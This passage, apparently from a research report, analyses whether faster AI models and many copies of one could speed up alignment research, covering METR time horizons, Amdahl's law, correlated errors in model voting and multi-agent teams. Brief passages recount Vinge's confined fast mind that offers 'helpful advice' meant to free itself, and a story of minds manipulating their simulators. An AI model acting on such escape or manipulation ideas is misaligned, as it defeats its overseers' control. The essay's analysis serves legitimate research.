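These times leave out everything an agent does besides writing. Agents spend much of their time calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and each call has its own delays. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation, fast mode speeds up only the writing, not the wait before the first token. Vercel, a company that routes requests to AI models, lists a median speed of 84 tokens a second for the fast version of GPT-6 Astra, with a wait of about 1.1 seconds before the first token.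 At that speed, a 90-token tool command takes roughly 1.1 seconds to start and another 1.1 to write. Doubling the writing speed would save a quarter of that time and wouldn't change how long the tool takes to run.

In alignment research, the tool an AI waits on is often a training run. If one of the automated researchers on Claude Opus 4.8 spent five minutes thinking before each half-hour run, writing 14 times faster would shorten each round from 35 minutes to just over 30. Amodei said in his forecast that the physical world, or the software an AI interacts with, might limit its speed.

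A large fleet may not get the advertised speed either. Anthropic's service rejects fast requests that exceed a customer's limit or the available capacity, so the customer's software has to retry or use standard speed. OpenAI may move some traffic to standard processing when a customer's fast requests rise too quickly. Agents also lose time to mistakes and to waiting for people, who often had to step in on longer tasks at OpenAI. The investor Tunguz calculated from OpenAI's figures that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing power had bought three times as many work-hours. That would be about 13 times as much spending per hour of work, although the agents may also have taken on harder tasks.

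The number of tokens an AI uses relative to a person also varies by task. GPT-5 translates a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, as Denain and colleagues point out, but on METR's software tasks it used 3 to 33 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees used about a million output tokens each per day. At r = 10, that would equal most of the work of a full-time AI colleague for each employee, which suggests that 10 is too low for much of what agents do now.

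Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, according to CloudZero. Tokens per second is a poor measure of speed for a similar reason, because a model that writes twice as fast but needs twice as many tokens finishes no sooner. The same hardware supports twice the workforce if a new model needs half the tokens per task, and half the workforce if the model reasons at twice the length.

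## Does thinking faster make a mind of human quality superhuman?

If a researcher's work amounts to about 10 tokens a second, OpenAI's Ultrafast mode lets one copy of GPT-5.6 Sol write at up to 75 times a researcher's weekly pace. Writers on AI were arguing about minds this fast decades before anyone could use one. Some think a human mind run fast enough would be superhuman, while others think it would be the same mind with more time.

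### What a deadline changes

A mind that thinks as well as a good researcher but 20 times as fast can do in one year what would take the researcher 20 years of full-time work. For anyone who needs an answer within a year, that mind is superhuman at tasks that would take a person between one and 20 years, because no single human could finish them in time. Hiring more people may not close the gap, because some tasks consist of steps that must be done in order.

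The faster a mind runs, the wider the range of work it can finish by a given deadline. Bostrom describes an emulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. With a year until its deadline, it would have 10,000 years to think, longer than any person has ever had to work on anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, took the idea much further in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth, and people realise that it encodes a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later and a third ten years after that. With that long to study each one, physicists work out that the pictures show objects moving in a space with more dimensions than ours. The senders turn out to be aliens who think extremely slowly and are probably running our universe as a simulation. People learn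 the aliens' psychology, break into their computer network and persuade one of them to mix some chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from the moment the aliens start talking to them.

Yudkowsky argues that a fast enough thinker can learn far more from a little data than people expect. He says that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam feed would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame. He reasons that our own civilisation would think of it if it had ten years to study each frame.

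Half a billion years in three days is a speedup of about 60 billion, whereas each of the 1,000 instances would do about two months of work in that time. Yudkowsky's humans also have an average IQ of 140, one potential Einstein per thousand people, and a whole civilisation working on the problem. The narrator explains their victory by saying "we were smarter than them, and thought faster." The story illustrates well how time can make up for scarce data, but it doesn't show what speed alone would do for one mind of ordinary human quality.

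### A dog with a thousand years

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge was sure that speed alone could be dangerous. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their captors, who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the readers could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Vinge was arguing that nobody could safely confine a superintelligence, and his example required only a fast human mind.

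Vinge nevertheless called this only "weak superhumanity" and said strong superhumanity would take more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind shows that some minds will never solve some problems, however long they have. It doesn't show that people are in the dog's position on any problem they care about. People, unlike dogs, can write down what they learned last year and invent notation that makes the next step easier. But there may still be problems that are to us as algebra is to a dog, and we might have trouble recognising them. Vinge added that a dog mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. The rewiring would be a change in quality,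 so his exception supports the distinction between speed and quality.

The philosopher David Chalmers drew the same line more formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, compares two runaway processes. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, AIs of human-level intelligence design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. If each doubling of speed takes two years of the AIs' own time, it takes two calendar years at first, then one, then six months. The total approaches

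2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The laws of physics would stop the process before the speed became infinite, but by then the AIs could be enormously fast and no more intelligent than when they started. To combine the speed and intelligence explosions, Chalmers supposes that each machine builds a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Ten generations would take just under four years and produce machines 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. Without the 10% gains, they would be just as fast but no more intelligent than the first, which is why Chalmers calls the explosions "logically independent".

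But he only assumes that speed is no part of intelligence, to keep his argument simple. This assumption fits a little awkwardly with his proposal to measure intelligence purely by behaviour, because a faster mind would score higher on a timed test. Under his definitions, a human mind never becomes "AI+", an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, just by running faster. But he allows that emulated brains on faster hardware might build an AI+ much sooner than people could.

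The AI theorist Marcus Hutter took up the distinction in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers. He imagined a whole society living inside a computer. If the operator speeds up everything in it equally, the inhabitants notice no change in themselves or their neighbours, but the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the society speed up until they can no longer follow it. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would also find the outside world very slow, and *Superintelligence 5* mentions his suggestion that it might cope by being tiny or living in a virtual world.

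Hutter's two points of view explain much of the disagreement. A year of research at 20 times human pace looks from inside like 20 years of work by an ordinary good researcher, and from outside like one researcher doing in a year what no person could.

### Enough time for whom?

The benefit of extra speed depends on whether a human could do the task given enough time. If so, a faster mind of the same quality can do it sooner, and may be the only one that can meet a tight deadline. If not, the extra speed doesn't help with that task, unless the faster mind first uses it to build a better mind.

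Whether thinking faster makes a mind of human quality superhuman depends on who gets the extra time. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 after roughly seven years of work, using mathematics that many other people had developed long after Fermat's death. The question that matters for a single fast mind is whether Fermat would have found a proof if he had lived and worked alone for 357 years, and nobody knows the answer.

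The argument that the bootstrapping plans would be useful starts from what a whole field of people could do, but speeding up one instance only gives a single mind more time. At 20 times human pace, an instance does 20 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, or about half a career.

If one good researcher could solve the problem in less than a year, the plan hardly needs a fast one. If the problem would take that researcher 15 years, a fast instance could finish within the year and a person could not. If it would take 300 years, even the fast instance needs 15, so the company has to buy more speed or hope that many copies can share the work. If no amount of time would be enough, a possibility Carlsmith raises, speed helps only by leading to a better mind sooner, and that mind would also need aligning.

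There is little evidence about how large T is for alignment. People have often solved hard problems by keeping at them, which is some reason for hope. But they usually did so in large communities whose members and ideas kept changing, so their success is weaker evidence about what one researcher could do given a very long time.

### Staying on track

Twenty years of fast thinking are worth twenty years of human thinking only if the mind stays on track throughout. It has to remember which approaches it has ruled out, notice when the current one has failed, and keep the original question in mind. In Yudkowsky's story, humans manage this for half a billion years, with nine supergeniuses running the Earth while most of the species is frozen.

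Vinge was less hopeful. He expected a sped-up human mind to "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, and he thought any mind of fixed capacity would look like a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, a few thousand years pass in about a day. At 20 times, they take more than a century, so the looping is not a pressing concern for the 1,000 instances. Today's AI agents lose track of their work much sooner than that, and METR has tried to measure how soon.

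Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve amounts to

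chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵏ),

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If k were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. METR also checks that agents had enough tokens, so an agent that fails probably made a mistake that writing faster would not have prevented.

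METR also says that a long task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because the problems are independent and can be split up.

A fast model with a short horizon can do many short tasks, but this is not the same as 20 years of research on one problem. A model with a horizon of one working week that runs at 20 times human pace finishes a week-long job in about 8.4 hours, so it can do 20 of them in a calendar week. A 20-week project would be a chain of 20 such jobs, each building on the last. If the model gets each job right half the time and nobody checks its work, the whole chain succeeds about once in a million attempts.

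With a reliable check after every job, the model could repeat the ones it got wrong. It would need two attempts per job on average and finish the project in two weeks, still ten times faster than a person. But repeating a job helps only if the failure was bad luck. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the jobs in the chain split the same way, each would have a one-in-three chance of being one the model always fails, and the model would complete all 20 in about one project in 3,300. To do better, it would have to find ways round the jobs it couldn't do, which is a large part of what a good researcher does.

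### How long a task can models finish?

METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes how fast her forecast went out of date. In January 2026, when the longest horizon on record was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, she guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

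METR published a new version of the measure on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

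A fast instance would need a much longer time horizon to get the full benefit of its speed. At 20 times human pace, it does 20 researcher-years of work in a calendar year, or 1,040 researcher-weeks. Extending the horizon from one week to 1,040 weeks takes about ten doublings, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling. That is a long time to extrapolate the trend, but horizons have so far grown faster than forecasts like Cotra's predicted.

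The individual horizon estimates are less reliable than the growth rate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the others. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable, so it needed longer tasks.

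ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

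Even the growth rate of AI time horizons represents different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past 30 minutes, so their recent gains probably represent more progress than the early ones.

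### Where more time stops helping

More time can help people more than it helps an AI. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine learning research problems. With a two-hour limit, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents used the early hours well but gained much less from the later ones. Those models are long out of date, and the point at which people pull ahead has surely moved, but anyone who plans to run a model for the equivalent of years needs to know where that point is now.

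Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) tested models on simple questions with distracting details. One type of question mentions an apple and an orange, adds an irrelevant probability about the variety of one of them, and asks how many pieces of fruit there are. Some of the leading models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant detail. Real research also contains many irrelevant details, but the tasks were built to bring out this failure, so they do not show how often it happens in practice.

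METR's time horizons come mostly from tasks that a program can score, which are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds that those extrapolated from general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

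For alignment research, the most relevant results come from the tests of judgement in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, a common job in safety research, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. More hours might not have changed that, because a model that can't tell a good design from a bad one has no way to decide when to keep working. Leike suggested letting models try many things and filtering the results, but in this test filtering would not have turned up a useful design.

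## Do many copies of one researcher add up to a better researcher?

If extra time can't make up for poor research judgement, a company could try extra copies. A thousand copies can divide a project between them, all attempt the same problem and keep the best result, or each give an opinion and take a vote. A short formula gives the gain in each case, and the gain from each additional copy of the same mind usually shrinks quickly.

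### Dividing a project

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 weeks. Ninety of those weeks are spent on separate jobs, such as testing a long list of training methods, which different people could do at the same time. The other ten are spent on steps that each need the result of the one before. If 1,000 copies work on the project at human pace, they finish the separate jobs in less than a day, but the remaining steps still take ten weeks. The copies finish the project in 10.09 weeks, about 9.9 times as fast as one researcher.

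The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If N workers can split a share s of the work, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ N).

If the copies could split 90% of the work, even a million of them would finish just under 10 times as fast as one copy. If they could split 99%, 1,000 copies would finish 91 times as fast, and at 99.9% they would finish 500 times as fast.

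Running each copy 20 times faster speeds up both parts of the project. The chain then takes half a week instead of ten weeks, and the whole project finishes about 198 times faster than it would with one person. That is far less than 20,000 times faster, even though the company has the labour of 20,000 researchers. The project needs only 100 researcher-weeks of work, about 1% of what the 1,000 instances could do in that half week, so most of the copies spend the time waiting.

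When each step in a research project depends on the result of the one before, a faster copy finishes the whole sequence sooner. An extra copy can't start step five until another copy has finished step four, unless it guesses the result. If every step had ten possible results, 1,000 copies could prepare for every combination of results from the next three steps, but preparing for four steps would take 10,000 copies. Copies also can't prepare for results that nobody anticipated, which are often the most important ones in research.

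The idle copies could work on something else. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people who get more processors tend to use them to take on bigger problems. In the same way, the company could run hundreds of projects side by side. That suits alignment well if it consists of many separate problems, but if it depends on one long line of thought, the company needs faster copies.

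### Many attempts at one problem

When a problem resists splitting, every copy can try the whole of it. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 |

If one copy solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100, 1,000 copies will almost certainly solve it, but more attempts don't help with a problem that no copy could ever solve.

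In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested the formula on small language models that made many attempts at each of 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell as fast as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, because p was so small on a few of them that they stayed unsolved even after a very large number of attempts. It is hard to tell from repeated failures whether p is tiny or zero. If p is 0.01%, 1,000 attempts will all fail about nine times in ten.

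The models' failure in METR's test of evaluation design leaves a similar doubt about whether p, here the chance that a single design is useful, is zero or just small. Unless the models produced hundreds of designs, their failure is also consistent with a p of 1%, in which case 1,000 designs would include about ten useful ones.

Every copy has the same p, since all of them have the same knowledge and habits. In a field of 1,000 people, by contrast, one may know an obscure branch of mathematics that makes the problem easy, while the other 999 would never solve it. Running 1,000 copies is more like letting one person start afresh 1,000 times. An operator can give the copies different instructions or starting points, which should make their attempts somewhat more varied, though teams of automated alignment researchers have lost diversity too.

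### Finding the good attempt

Somebody also has to recognise the attempt that succeeded. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out what happens when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and the checker passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, about ten are right, and the checker passes nine of them. It also passes about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those that passed is right only about 15% of the time, even though the 1,000 attempts almost certainly include a right answer.

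Making more attempts doesn't raise the share of passing answers that are right, because the right and wrong answers that pass a checker increase in proportion. If one answer in 100 is right and the checker passes all the right ones, it can pass no more than about one wrong answer in 1,000 for that share to reach 90%. Harder problems need stricter checkers because right answers are rarer. In mathematics, a program that checks formal proofs is strict enough for almost any problem. Alignment research has no equivalent for questions like whether a safety strategy is sound.

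Asking the same checker again helps little, because it will probably accept a wrong answer that it accepted before. If it accepts a particular wrong answer more than half the time, that answer is more likely to pass a majority vote of several checks than a single check.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how much a bad checker lowers a model's score. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of a set of school maths problems, and a checker picked one. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 77% of the problems, so the model scored 77% with a perfect checker. The experimenters then flipped some of the checker's verdicts at random. The score fell to 53% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 29% with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the verdicts were pure noise and the score was 21%, no better than taking one answer without checking. A checker that looked only at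 whether the answer had the right format also scored 21%, because format was almost unrelated to correctness.

### The best of a thousand

Research results usually come in degrees, so the company may care more about how good its best result is than about success or failure. Suppose the quality of one copy's attempts follows a bell curve. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how far above the average the best of n attempts should be, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread):

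(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴.

The best of ten attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A million attempts bring it only to 4.9.

Keeping the best of many attempts is the clearest way for extra copies to produce better research as well as more of it. How much this helps depends on how much the attempts differ. If they vary as widely as the work of different human researchers, the best of 1,000 would look like the work of a one-in-a-thousand researcher. If they vary only a fifth as much, the best would be about 0.65 of a human standard deviation above the copy's usual level, which is roughly the gap between an average researcher and one at the 75th percentile.

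The company has to find the best attempt, though, and a noisy score favours lucky ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the error. If the company scores the attempts on fresh test data, the winner's score overstates its real quality, on average, by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the spread of the scores, κ is the expected lead of the best attempt in units of σ (3.2 for 1,000 attempts), and h² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If half of the variation is noise, the winner of 1,000 attempts scores 3.2σ above the average, but its real quality is on average only 1.6σ above. That is still a sizeable lead, so choosing the winner is a good decision, but a company that reports the winning score as its improvement reports twice what it achieved. Testing the winner again on new data would correct this.

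The bias is worse when most of the changes do harm. Suppose a change makes a model worse by some amount e, and the test's random error is typically about as large as e. If the company keeps the change only when the test shows an improvement, the results for kept changes will overstate their effect by 1.53e on average, so damage of size e will look like a gain of about half that size. Agents that repeatedly try to raise a safety score will run into this problem, and the more attempts they make, the more harmful changes will get through.

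### Pooling opinions

Copies can also judge the work. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that if each voter is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. But copies of a model share their training and weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out the effect for n voters who are each right with probability p. If the average correlation between them is c, the variance of the share of right votes is

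(p(1 − p) ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)c).

For independent voters the second bracket equals 1, and the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. With any lasting correlation it stops shrinking at p(1 − p)c. The n voters are therefore worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. At c = 0.1, 1,000 copies count as 9.9, and no number of copies could count as more than 10.

The speedup in the 100-week project example is also 9.9, because this formula can be rearranged into Amdahl's law, with the correlation between opinions in place of the share of work that can't be split. The same table therefore works for both.

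| Unsplittable share of the work, or correlation between opinions | What 1,000 copies are worth | The most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine leading models from seven companies. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of the 100 people who had labelled that pair. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. It would have been right about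 94% of the time if their errors had been independent.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Such shared mistakes are especially worrying when AI systems assess the safety of other AI systems.

People make correlated errors too. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on similar questions, roughly twice the figure for the models. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and a judge who disagrees with the majority label may be right, so these figures measure agreement with most people as much as accuracy.

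Using models from different companies helped only slightly. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in the results of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If that holds as models improve, pooling will become somewhat less useful.

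### Copies of the same model

These studies compare different models, while the 1,000 instances are copies of a single one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) comes closer to that case. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times each, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Two of the models could answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. On graduate-level science questions with four options, two wrong answers from the smaller model matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons.

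A model that thinks before it answers is more consistent in its mistakes, but it also makes fewer of them. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on the main set of maths problems, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether the models reasoned or not. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and problem set reliably beat a plain vote.

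A majority vote among different models is often less accurate than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) reports that a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of the groups of three models it examined, although in every group the best model missed some questions that another member got right.

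*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for mixed groups. It uses agreement among several different models to choose between 12 candidate answers written by one strong model. On one set of problems, this found the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the strong model's own most common answer. The paper compares ways of choosing from the same 12 answers, so its result doesn't contradict the finding that the best single model often beats a vote. The gain came from having judges whose errors were less alike, which a company can't get by running more copies of one model.

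Neither Kohli nor Althoubi measured c for copies of one model judging research, and the value probably depends on the question. If c is 0.4, about what Kohli found between different models, 1,000 copies are worth two or three independent opinions. Adding a few different kinds of judges, including humans, could raise that number more than adding another 1,000 copies.

### Sharing out the thinking

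Voting works only if every copy can take in the whole question. When a problem is too big for that, the copies would have to divide up the reasoning. Factored cognition is the idea that a hard problem can be broken into small pieces that workers can solve without knowing what the whole problem is. It appealed to alignment researchers because it might let people build a strong system from many copies of a weak one they already trusted.

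The research organisation Ought tested the idea in 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the experiment. Each player had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem before passing their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The players started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them, and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at the slowest pace, 48 hours would have been enough to solve 32.

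The comparison is rough because the players spread their time thinly over the problems and had no practice at working this way, but how they failed is more informative. One participant recalled sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read what earlier players had tried. Players made progress when someone before them had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain had 41 players and did not solve its problem, probably because nobody had time to find an error in one line of code.

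Copies of a model have an advantage over these programmers, because the next copy can start with the last one's working memory instead of reading its notes. But the next copy then has to hold the whole problem in memory, which factored cognition was meant to avoid.

Ought (2020) also tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely a single step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

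The judges sorted 55% of 49 claims correctly when they saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when they saw both smaller claims and quotations. So people who each saw only a fragment could together do better than guessing. But Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, and the gap between 65% and 69% may be chance. The judges also disagreed widely with one another. Under one setting, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence, which is hard to notice when you can see only one step of an argument.

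EleutherAI, an open research group, tested factored cognition on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Factored cognition means splitting a problem into smaller steps. On nested arithmetic problems, GPT-3 got 15% right at one level of nesting, 4% at two and 2% at three when it answered in one go. Working step by step, it got 66%, 39% and 17%. The gains shrank with depth because a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

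### When do teams of agents beat one agent?

Today's agents can handle much larger pieces of work than GPT-3 could, and they can talk to each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In the simplest kind, the agents worked alone and the system combined their outputs. In others, the agents debated, or a coordinator assigned the jobs and checked the results. The experiment covered nine models and six sets of tasks, with 260 combinations in all, and every arrangement had the same total thinking budget.

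On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63% and a single agent 35%, a relative gain of about 81%. One agent could read news about regulation while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The task was a short sequence of steps, and the team spent its budget on messages about it.

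Teams also tended to hurt performance when a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks, and this pattern held up best in the statistical checks. This is a difficulty for the bootstrapping plans, which would use agents that are already good at their work. But the 45% line comes from 2025 models on tasks of that time, and better agents would fall back below it on harder tasks.

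The study's best-known result is that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. Those figures measure the extra work that errors caused, which the researchers estimated from the tokens in the transcripts. By the simpler measure of how many tasks failed, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3. A coordinator who checks the work does seem to help, but much less than the first two figures suggest.

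Coordinating agents takes many extra turns of reasoning. A single agent needed about seven turns per task, and a team with a coordinator needed about 28. In teams of up to nine agents, the total number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than tripled the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit for agents that build web applications. The tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight, and rose after that. A company with 1,000 instances would probably do better to split them into a hundred or so small teams than to run them as one.

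Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a team of agents might not reason better than one agent, even if the team communicates well. An agent derives its messages from what it already knows, so a message can't contain more information about the right answer than the sender had, and it usually contains less. Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five kinds of team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best, except when the token budget was too small for any of them to reason properly.

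Their argument holds for an agent that makes full use of everything in its memory. Real models do this less well as the memory gets longer and fills with distractions, so on long research projects, a team that divides the material into clean parts can match a single agent and sometimes outperform it.

These comparisons hold the budget equal, which is the right way to find out whether a team thinks better than one agent with the same resources. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) also reports a comparison in which the team gets two to three times as much computing power and still only ties. But a company running 1,000 copies has plenty of computing power and is short of time, and a single agent given the whole budget would take longer to finish.

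*RoboTeam* (2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent, all running GPT-6.1 Sol, on tasks that involve controlling groups of robot arms. The teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on a typical task that both could do. With the largest groups of arms, a typical task took the single agent 22 hours and a team with a hierarchy 5.5 hours. The speed required extra tokens because agents in a team have to read each other's messages. The fastest arrangements used nearly twice as many tokens as one that brought in helpers only when it could divide the work. Within six hours per task, the teams finished 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent finished 14. With more time, the teams and the single agent each finished between 27 and 29.

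## What have teams of AI researchers achieved so far?

The robot-arm teams mostly gained speed, but a team of AI researchers has done far better on one alignment problem than the people who tried it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the experiment for a general audience, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details.

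The problem is weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, and some of their corrections will be wrong. Researchers can't study this directly yet, so they use a small, weak model to stand in for the human and a larger, stronger one for the smarter AI. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. A good method brings the strong model's performance close to what it would have been with correct labels.

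The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

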